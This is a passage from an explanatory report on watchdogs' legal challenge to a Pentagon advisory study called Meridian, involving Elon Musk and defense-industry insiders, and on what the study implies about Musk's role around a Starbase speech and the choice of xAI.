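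An earlier lawsuit, *VoteVets Action Fund v. United States Department of Veterans Affairs*, also helps the watchdogs. It concerned three members of Trump's Florida club who had informally advised the department. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the suit in 2019, but the appeals court revived it in 2021. If three men with no official title could plausibly amount to an advisory committee, the argument is stronger for a study with a memorandum, named leaders and a deadline.

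Even if the Pentagon wins, MITRE's safeguards may do little to stop self-interested recommendations. Federal rules require research centres like MITRE's to be objective and free of organisational conflicts of interest. But MITRE depends on the government for its work, and to resist such a recommendation it might have to overrule men the defense secretary chose.

In mid-November the watchdogs asked the court to cancel Hegseth's memorandum, halt Meridian until it complies with the law, and bar the Pentagon from relying on its recommendations. According to CREW's *Watchdogs seek ruling to halt Pentagon panel stacked with defense industry insiders* (2026), the watchdogs also want an order to preserve all the project's records. No ruling appears to be public as of early December 2026. Delay helps the Pentagon, because Hegseth could have the findings by 28 January. A judge could still order him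 not to act on them, but it would be very hard to tell whether the findings influenced a later decision.

### Meridian and the Starbase launch

Hegseth created Meridian more than eight months after the Starbase speech, so it is not evidence that Musk influenced the launch orders or the choice of xAI. But it suggests that Musk was more than the owner of a convenient venue in January, since Hegseth was already praising his ideas about weapons then and later gave him a formal say in which weapons to develop.

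Meridian also makes it less likely that Musk held a secret post in January. When Hegseth wanted Musk as an adviser, he said so in a public speech and signed a memorandum, although he left Musk's legal status unclear.

Emails about how Hegseth came to choose Musk would be more useful than the study. If the two men were already discussing such a role in January, Hegseth was promoting the products of a man he was recruiting as an adviser. If the idea came up only in the summer, Meridian has little bearing on the speech. The watchdogs have asked the court to preserve Meridian's records, which may not include emails from before the project existed.
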